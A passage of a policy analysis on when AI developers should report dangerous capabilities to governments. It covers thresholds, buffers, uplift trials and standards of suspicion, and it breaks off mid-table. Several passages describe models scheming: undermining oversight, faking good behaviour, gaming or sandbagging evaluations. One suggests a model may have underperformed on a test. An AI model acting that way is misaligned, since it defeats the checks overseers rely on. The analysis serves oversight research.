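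Each company also has a second threshold, which is higher than the first at Anthropic and OpenAI and lower at Google DeepMind. A model crosses Anthropic's if it lets a well-funded team develop a novel weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. It reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat itself. Google DeepMind's is a "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. So "threshold crossed" would mean something different in a notice from each company. Pistillo and Stix (2024) criticized this lack of uniformity in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* and wanted developers to agree on common definitions.

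### Which companies promise to tell a government

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind firmly promises to tell a government every time a model crosses a threshold.

Anthropic came closer in its 2024 policy, which Pistillo and Stix quote as promising to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the second tier of safeguards, ASL-2. They noted that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would do so. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, no longer contains that promise, although it leaves legal requirements to separate documents. For novel weapons, Anthropic does say it will share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers.

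Anthropic's policy otherwise relies on publication. The company commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds. If it determines that an internal model poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This 30-day requirement does not cover biological and chemical weapons, so the policy would let Anthropic internally use a model that could help build them without publishing anything about that ability until it released the model.

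Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It might then share evaluation results and its plans for reducing the risk. Because the risk must be "unmitigated", the policy gives the company no reason to tell anyone about a model if it judges its safeguards adequate, even if a thief could copy the model and run it without them.

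Pistillo and Stix found no mechanism in the original 2023 version of OpenAI's framework for notifying a government. In its August post about Astra, OpenAI said it would work with relevant government agencies to test the model, but that commitment covers only Astra. A government that wants notices from all three companies, on the same terms, would have to require them.

### The classified line for "covered frontier models"

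The US government has set its own threshold for a voluntary program. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets that level, after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens would not be covered on that basis.

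The threshold is classified too, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Reports collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) suggest that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the unanswered questions.

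Keeping the test problems secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and they might show an adversary where American systems are weak. But hiding the threshold too burdens a developer that wants to comply. It can't run the comparison itself, so it has to show officials a model just to learn whether it was supposed to. It also can't tell how close its next model is to the threshold, or whether to leave a month for review before a launch. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will cross the threshold, and that it can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that one official both sets the standard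 and applies it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

Smaller developers are in a worse position. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and some companies that work with these models do not know whether they could submit one.

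De Mooy's alternative comes from export controls. For decades the US government has published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish the kinds of cyber ability that lead to a review and keep the test problems classified. Something like this is close to essential for a mandatory reporting trigger, because people can't comply with a duty if they aren't allowed to know its terms.

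Officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models to the program as close to launch-ready as possible. The NSA could therefore learn months late, or not at all, about a dangerous ability that appears halfway through training or in a model the company keeps for itself.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Many AI rules base their thresholds on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, instead of on test results. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 has high-impact capabilities. According to De Mooy, rules use compute because it is measurable, developers know the figure before training starts, and large amounts require expensive hardware. A compute threshold also doesn't require agreement on what "dangerous" means.

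A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency to illustrate normal progress. If that gain came every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^25 operations (10^26 ÷ 3²) two years later. After three years, it would need about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold as well. All three models would have the same ability, but a fixed threshold would cover only the first in California and the first two in Europe.

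De Mooy also notes that a developer can plan its training to stay just under the limit, or change what a finished model can do through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which may use little extra compute.

Hastings-Woodhouse makes better use of compute, as one of three reporting triggers inside a government-run project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever "effective compute", which counts gains in algorithmic efficiency along with raw operations, had grown by a set factor. Companies' policies had already used such factors to schedule tests. OpenAI's called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. In a law for private developers, compute could determine who has to test and how often, and the test results could determine what they have to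 report.

### Precursory capabilities

Pistillo and Stix, of the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, would start the warnings much earlier. They propose breaking each dangerous capability into precursory capabilities, the simpler skills it requires. The idea comes from the event trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. Pistillo and Stix give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be able to pick the lock. That requires skill with tools, which in turn requires the ability to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

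They arrange these skills in zones that run toward a red line. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Slightly shortened, the sequence is:

1. The model can reason about itself and achieve goals.
2. It can reason that others can affect it, and that oversight measures might apply to it.
3. It can reason about how its goals differ from other people's, and about pursuing them covertly.
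4. It can reason that discovery would make success less likely, and that it needs to undermine oversight.
5. It can pursue goals covertly, lie about its abilities and fake good behavior in evaluations.
6. It can do all this under strong oversight.
7. It can game evaluations and avoid being noticed.

Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about each precursory capability when testers first identified it, before releasing the model. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as models approached the red line, classifying it if necessary.

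The example is a strong argument for starting early, perhaps stronger than Pistillo and Stix intended. A model at the last stage can defeat the evaluation meant to show that it has reached that stage, so a trigger set at the red line might never go off. Tests are much more reliable in the earlier zones.

But the earliest zones describe almost any modern chatbot, so officials would learn nothing from a report that a model can reason about itself. It is also hard to prove that a dangerous ability requires a particular skill, because a model may reach that ability by a route no human expert would take. Pistillo and Stix say their sequence is only illustrative and hope that others will map the connections in more detail.

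Similarly, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" in 2024. Reaching it no longer automatically required stronger safeguards, but led to more testing and faster preparation. A reporting law could likewise cover early precursors in routine reports and reserve urgent notices for the last few zones.

### How large a buffer defenders need

A simpler way to get an earlier warning is to keep a single test and set the reporting threshold below the level considered dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends such a buffer, with very conservative thresholds while the science of evaluation is young. The right size for the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how long defenders need to prepare.

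Suppose a hacking test is scored out of 100, and experts agree that a model scoring 80 could cripple a power grid. A developer finishes a new model every three months, tests it that day and reports the result immediately. Each model has scored 8 points higher than the last, and power companies need six months to prepare.

| Month | Model | Score if gains stay steady | Score if gains double after model D |
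|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | B | 48 | 48 |
| 6 | C | 56 | 56 |
| 9 | D | 64 | 64 |
| 12 | E | 72 | 80 |
| 15 | F | 80 | 96 |

Six months covers two models, each adding 8 points, so the buffer has to be 16 points and the reporting line goes at 80 − 16 = 64. With steady gains, this gives exactly six months' notice. The developer reports model D in month 9, and model F reaches the danger level of 80 in month 15.

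If gains double after model D, model E reaches 80 in month 12 and defenders get only three months. Guarding against gains of 16 points would require a buffer of 32 points, which would lower the line to 48. The developer would then report model B in month 3. If progress stayed steady, that report would come a year before the danger, and its recipients might reasonably have put it aside.

Testing errors also shrink the buffer. If weak elicitation makes every score 8 points too low, model D appears to score 56, and the developer reports nothing until model E, three months before the danger. Testing every second model has the same effect, because the developer tests only A, C and E and again reports in month 12.

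Google DeepMind uses a version of this method, with "alert thresholds" meant to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or adjust the threshold. It can also move the threshold if a model sets off the alert but still seems far from the critical level. That is sensible inside a company, but under a reporting law the regulator ought to approve such changes, because raising the threshold delays the report.

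Although a compute buffer is easy to calculate, it is hard to predict how much capability a model will gain within it. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of six times effective compute, but the company later dropped the fixed number. Its change log (Anthropic, 2026) records that by October 2024 it had found that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques.

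### How a dangerous model can stay under the line

The same review in 2024 found weak elicitation in some of Anthropic's evaluations, which had left out basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush, although testing half as often can delay a warning even if the tests are better. Other companies may have been further behind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison by the evaluation group METR, found that seven of twelve company policies covered elicitation.

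A test can also become too easy. Once every new model scores close to the maximum, the test is saturated and can no longer show that a model is below a dangerous level, so the developer has to rely on opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already decided to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That trigger compares a new model with an old one and needs no absolute score, but it requires a report for nearly every major model.

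Models that recognize signs of testing pose a harder problem, because more careful testing may not help. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and Google DeepMind has a separate tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A low score from such a model is weak evidence that it is safe. A law could stop accepting low scores as clearance once a model has shown that it can underperform on purpose. The developer would then have to find other evidence that the model is below the threshold, or report the model.

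It is hard to say when a model crossed a threshold if it improved gradually over many updates, none of which looked important on its own. Google DeepMind guards against this by comparing each new version with the last one that was fully assessed, so that the comparison includes all the small gains since then. This is a good rule that a law could copy.

The wording of a threshold can shift as models approach it. Anthropic revised or clarified its threshold for automated research in both April and July 2026, and says the threshold has been hard to apply. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress is no faster than before because other sources of progress have slowed. This fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but it means a model could do a large share of a laboratory's research without crossing the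 threshold.

### The cryptographic weaknesses as a test

These problems concern abilities that someone thought to list. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, after telling the US government, show what happens with abilities that no one listed. Suppose a law had required each company to report whenever one of its models crossed a threshold in its own policies.

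Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its threshold for automated research comes closest, because it covers "domains where fast progress could cause threats to international security", and cryptography is surely one. But the policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, and for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. The threshold also requires a model to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, which a single discovery does not establish. Whether the finding fits the general description is debatable, but the test would have missed it.

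OpenAI's cyber thresholds are about carrying out attacks. A model reaches the High level by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The Critical level requires working exploits or new attack strategies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions automated vulnerability discovery, but as a way of enabling large cyberattacks. A weakness in the mathematics of a cipher, which officials considered no immediate threat, doesn't clearly fit any of these.

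OpenAI had also said by September that Astra had reached the Critical level. If the model that found the weaknesses was at least as capable as Astra, the company's one report about crossing the threshold would have been due months earlier, and the discovery would not have required another. This is a general weakness of thresholds, because a model already above one can keep making dangerous discoveries without triggering another report.

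The other designs would not have done much better. A compute threshold would have shown only that the models were large. Zones and buffers work only if someone has already mapped or measured the ability. The NSA's benchmarks might include codebreaking, but outsiders cannot know.

A regulator that revised its list every few months could still have added codebreaking before December. In July, Anthropic published attacks on HAWK and a reduced version of AES, which look like what Pistillo and Stix call precursory capabilities, in this case for attacks on systems in use. Frequent revision will not help with an ability that appears without precursors, but it would reduce the number of surprises.

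### Whether a catch-all clause would close the gap

A law could end its list with "any other capability that poses a comparable risk to public safety or national security". This clause would probably have covered the December findings, since both companies plainly understood their importance. But it would bring back the vagueness that a list of thresholds is supposed to remove, because "comparable" is no easier to apply than "serious" was in the presidential order of 2023.

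Lawmakers could narrow the clause by requiring reports only of findings that would lead the operators of a widely used security, health or infrastructure system to replace it or change how it works. The cryptographic weaknesses easily meet that test, given how the NSA and both companies responded. But the test would also cover ordinary software flaws, which operators patch every day, so the law would have to exempt flaws that the usual disclosure channels can handle.

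The penalties could also differ. A developer that doesn't report crossing a listed threshold has little excuse, provided the law publishes the line and the cut-off. Under a catch-all clause, it would be fairer to punish silence only if the company's own staff had concluded that the finding qualified and managers failed to report it. The clause would miss some discoveries, because a company that honestly overlooked a result's importance would not be penalized, but companies would have less reason to report everything out of fear.

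On those terms, a catch-all clause seems worth including, mainly because it would help keep the list current. De Mooy wants any threshold to come with an authority to update the criteria as the technology changes, and that authority needs information about new capabilities. The first report of a codebreaking model would have to be made under the catch-all clause. The regulator could then name the ability, commission a test and set a cut-off for the next such model.

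## Evidence of uplift over existing resources

A law could also base its trigger on measured uplift. A developer would have to report if people with the model did much better at a harmful task than people with only existing resources (the baseline).

Comparing a model with existing resources screens out findings that sound alarming but add little to what is already available. A chatbot that can recite a textbook chapter on anthrax may do well on a biology test, but anyone can read the same chapter in a library. However, uplift takes much more work to measure than a test score, and the result depends heavily on how the developer calculates it.

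### How to calculate uplift

Uplift is a difference between two chances of success:

uplift = P(success with the model and existing resources) − P(success with existing resources alone)

The result is in percentage points. Many researchers divide the first chance by the second instead, which gives a ratio. The two forms can point in different directions:

| Task | Success without the model | Success with it | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
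|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3× | 20 |
| Moderately hard | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5× | 200 |

A trigger set at a doubling of the success rate would require a report for only the very hard task, while one set at a rise of 10 percentage points would require a report for only the other task.

Which of these matters more depends on how many people will try and how much harm each success does. If the very hard task is releasing a pandemic virus and the other task is breaking into a small firm's payroll system, the 2-point gain is much worse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) therefore expresses uplift as a difference in expected harm per year. This measure is closer to what a government wants to know, but estimating it takes a lot of guesswork, and the paper acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false.

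The choice between measuring uplift as a difference or a ratio also affects whose uplift counts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a state weapons program may gain less in relative terms than a lone amateur because it starts from a higher level, but even a modest improvement to the program could matter more in absolute terms. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. A law could do the same, and require a report if either the difference or the ratio passed its cut-off.

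### How an uplift trial works

To test whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, researchers ask participants to write a plan or do similar laboratory work with something harmless, because they can't let amateurs attempt the real thing. They split the participants into two groups at random, so that talent and experience roughly even out, and give everyone the same task, the same amount of time and access to the internet. Only one group also gets the model, preferably with its safeguards off, since the aim is to measure what the model can do.

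The participants should resemble the people the researchers are worried about. For biology, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required at least one college course in a relevant life science but no completed degree. Keeping the comparison group away from AI is hard because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used firewalls to block every AI tool the researchers knew of.

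Graders then score the work without knowing who had the model. Researchers also need to define success beforehand, or they may choose whichever measure gives the answer they hoped for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### Trials of planning and knowledge

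In 2024, RAND, a US research organization, published one of the early controlled trials. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64; chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time). RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest. OpenAI also published a study in 2024, and according to Hong and colleagues, both studies tested planning and information-gathering on paper, not laboratory work.

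By 2025 the results were different. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4.

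A plan can earn 63% of the marks and still fail because of one bad step, so the grade does not measure its chance of success. Every participant made critical errors, so the chance of producing a working weapon from these plans may have been close to zero in all the groups.

Anthropic decided that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower cut-off, but close enough that the company could not rule out the danger, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times the control group's 25% is 125%, so no model could have reached the upper cut-off unless the scale went above 100%, which Anthropic did not say. Lawmakers could easily make the same mistake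 if they wrote a ratio into a statute before anyone had measured the baseline.

Few companies were running such trials at the time. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.

The largest effect so far comes from questions and computer tasks in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, only ten of the 57 did the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so the evidence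 is thinner than the total number of participants suggests.

Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. An uplift trial can therefore understate the danger if its participants use AI poorly, or if a real attacker would give the model the whole task.

Gupta and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, ran a much bigger trial, in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only the internet, some had a pre-release model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model the next day. Uplift counted as "material" only if the model improved both new and revised plans on the same measure. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range.

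Only the radiological plans met this standard for material uplift. But experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones. Plans in all four fields passed the researchers' separate threshold for expert-level instruction. A reporting trigger based on that threshold would have produced four reports, and a trigger based on material uplift would have produced one. This is the best evidence that measuring uplift can reduce false alarms, although nobody can check the experts' judgments by carrying out the attacks.

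Amazon then added safeguards and retrained the model, and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. A reporting law should still cover the original result, because another company's model might have the same radiological ability without the fixes.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI would help people do physical laboratory work. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The participants got safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

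The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Taken at face value, the uplift was −1.4 percentage points.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, at the low rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

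Other measures favored AI a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They pooled the tasks after seeing the results, so this estimate deserves less weight than the main measure. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

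The participants' experience may explain why the benefit was small. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. An even smaller laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared the internet plus ChatGPT o1 with the internet alone but had too few participants to reach a statistically significant result.

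Hong and Zhang's teams used overlapping models from mid-2025, so differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between a fourfold improvement in work done on a computer and no clear improvement in completing the laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such estimates directly and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. An uplift trigger would therefore have to specify which of these steps it covers. Planning and troubleshooting are better for an early warning because uplift seems to have appeared there first. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025, so the laboratory result may already be out of date.

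### Whether a small gain from a small trial is meaningful

Suppose 8 of 20 people succeed with a model and 4 of 20 succeed without it. The uplift is 40% − 20% = 20 points, and the ratio is 2×. To see how far chance could have moved that result, a researcher calculates the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary between trials of this size:

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14

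A rough 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about −8 points to +48. The model might slightly reduce people's chances or more than triple them.

By Amazon's standard, this is not meaningful uplift, because the gain is large enough but not statistically significant. It would also be acceptable under Anthropic's cut-offs for Opus 4, since 2× is below 2.8×, though Anthropic's actual decision shows that it considered uncertainty as well. Still, the best single estimate from these data is a 20-point gain in the ability to carry out a mass-casualty attack, which would be terrible, and an official would surely want to hear about it.

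Requiring statistical significance before a report is due would also give developers a reason to run small trials. With 40 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from just above 0 to about 40 points, and the developer would have to report. A company that would rather not report could recruit only 20 per group. A trial needs about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 40%, and more than 750 per group to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, which is larger than any of these trials. The rule would therefore work worst for the hardest and perhaps most dangerous tasks.

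Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a real trial of this size. Reflection gave ten people its open-weight model Beam and ten people a rival open model, Kimi K3, and asked all 20 to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus in five hours. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

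Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The many scores of zero suggest that the task was still very hard with either model. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it did not measure uplift over non-AI resources. Dismissing the person who scored 56 as an outlier is also awkward, because biosecurity experts fear a single capable amateur.

A better rule would require a report whenever the best estimate of uplift exceeds a stated size, and the report would include the confidence interval to show officials how uncertain the estimate is. A developer relying on a negative result would have to run a trial large enough to detect uplift of that size. This rule would produce some false alarms, but reporting is far less burdensome than delaying a release.

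### Which existing resources to compare with

"Existing resources" can mean what people had in a fixed year or what they have now, including the latest models. A law might require a report when a new model raises people's success rate on a task by 5 percentage points. If 10% of people succeed without AI and each of five new models adds 4 points, the rate would reach 30% without triggering a report when each model is compared with the previous one. If the baseline were instead fixed at the 10% rate, the second model would trigger a report.

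| Model | Success rate | Gain over previous model | Gain over original 10% | Gain since last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 18% | 4 | 8 (report) | 8 (report) |
| C | 22% | 4 | 12 (report) | 4 |
| D | 26% | 4 | 16 (report) | 8 (report) |
| E | 30% | 4 | 20 (report) | 4 |

If a developer compares each model only with the one before, the success rate can triple over successive models without any single increase requiring a report. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to using only existing models as a baseline, and warns that doing so could let total risk grow exponentially.

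Some companies have used a fixed baseline. In its tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with tools available in 2023. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as quoted by AI Lab Watch, has a baseline of "tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out.

The case for a moving baseline is that it isolates what a particular release adds. If an attacker can already download a model that does the same thing, withholding a new one achieves very little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models for this reason, but adds that the comparison at release does not establish how much harm could follow later.

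Beam shows how much a finding of uplift can depend on the baseline. It scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models, all of which beat the expert reference score of 31%. Reflection nonetheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as not materially expanding the threat compared with similar open models. The rating follows from that definition, because four other models had scored within about a point of Beam. It does not measure how much all 13 models together have added to what an amateur could do in 2021.

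A moving baseline can also mislead if the previous model scored unusually poorly. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, people planning virology work made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview's improvement therefore looks larger when measured against Opus 4.6 than against Opus 4.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that Opus 4.6 might have recognized the test and underperformed.

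A fixed baseline eventually makes every new model reportable, and the reports are then no longer very informative. Participants who can work as people did in 2021 are also getting hard to find. The moving baseline seems more useful for deciding whether to release a model. For a reporting law, a good compromise is to measure the gain since the last report, as in the table's final column. Small gains would add up until someone had to report them, but officials would get two reports instead of four. The developer could state the gain over today's best available model in the same report.

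### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organizations, which would use it to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. If the law had included an uplift trigger, someone would have had to show how much of this capability was new. Models were already good at hacking throughout 2025, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as also a notable jump.

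Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gathered the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of the ability to exploit flaws, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). People who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a step up over earlier models.

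Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws but that its practical advantage over earlier models was unclear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and nobody had spent that much searching with earlier ones. Epoch AI also notes that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its gains were clearer in sorting serious flaws from trivial ones and in raising fewer false alarms overall.

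The evidence lacks a control group. Researchers could have given Mythos Preview and an older model the same code, budget and time, then counted the real flaws each found. That would take days rather than months, because agents can do the work without human participants. A reporting law could reasonably require this kind of test whenever a developer believes it has made a large advance in hacking ability.

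"Seven months ahead of trend" also measures surprise more than danger. A model that arrived on trend could be just as harmful, and defenders would need to know about it just as much.

Later models in the same family show how the choice of baseline can decide whether a report is required. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. On one set of simulated attacks that Epoch AI lists, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. If a gain of 10 percentage points triggered a report, Mythos 5 would have to be reported when compared with Opus 4.8 (a gain of 20.1 points) but not when compared with Mythos Preview (7.5 points). Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public, so most attackers could not have used it. A baseline for misuse should leave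 out restricted models, because otherwise a company could lower the measured uplift of its next product by first giving a similar model to a few trusted partners.

### Whether trials are too slow for an early warning

One objection to an uplift trigger is that the evidence will come too late. Hong and colleagues spent eight weeks in the laboratory and published about six months after the last session. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while the trial was running. Amazon's team invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and obtained four to six expert reviews of each plan. If a law required evidence like this before any report was due, a developer could have its next model ready before it reported on the previous one.

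This is a strong objection to making a finished trial the only trigger, but a much weaker one if quicker tests can prompt a first notice. Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule out a danger, which are relatively easy to run, from tests that can confirm it, which typically need human trials. For its long virology tasks, a score under 50% ruled out the capability level of concern, a score over 80% pointed to it, and a score in between meant more evaluation was needed. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. A law could require a notice as soon as tests can no longer rule out the danger, then use the trial to confirm or correct that notice.

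Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Opus 4 because improving test scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. If that evidence justified restrictions on a commercial product, it should also justify notifying a government office.

Quick tests are poor proof of uplift, though. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out much of the real work. If the law required a notice whenever a model beat the experts on the pathogen test that Reflection used, all 13 open models would have required one.

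A low score can also understate what a model can do. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human participants in one RNA design task had two to ten times the resources given to the model. A fairer comparison might have produced a higher score and triggered a report.

Ho and Berg suggest running in-depth laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for each new model. The trials could also show which benchmark scores correspond to real uplift, so regulators could adjust the score that requires a first notice. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models, which may provide some of this evidence.

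Some discoveries can be checked directly, without a trial. Mathematicians could verify that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so the companies did not have to recruit volunteers. The baseline was that no one was publicly known to have found these weaknesses before. An intelligence agency might have found them years ago and kept them secret, but a company can only compare its model with what it knows about.

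## Expert suspicion before confirmation

Most dangerous capabilities take much longer to confirm than a weakness in a cipher. A law could instead require a report once qualified people suspect a model has such a capability. Officials would hear about it sooner, but on weaker evidence. How well this would work depends on how strong the suspicion has to be and who has to hold it.

### Five standards of belief

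Suppose a developer turns off a new model's safeguards and tests whether it could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. A score below 50% would rule out serious help, and a score above 80% would be evidence of it. The model scores 70%. Two outside virologists who read its answers think the instructions would get a beginner past a step that usually stops people. A third finds a mistake that would probably ruin the work. No one has tried the instructions in a laboratory, and the testing team estimates a chance of about 30% that the model could seriously help a beginner.

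Whether the developer has to report this finding depends on the law's standard of belief.

| Standard | What it requires | Is a report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Someone can describe how the model might have the capability | Yes, but one would be due for almost any advanced model, even before testing |
| Cannot rule out | Testing has not shown that the model is below the danger level | Yes, because the score is above 50% |
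| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts would make a qualified person suspect the capability | Probably, because two virologists gave specific reasons |
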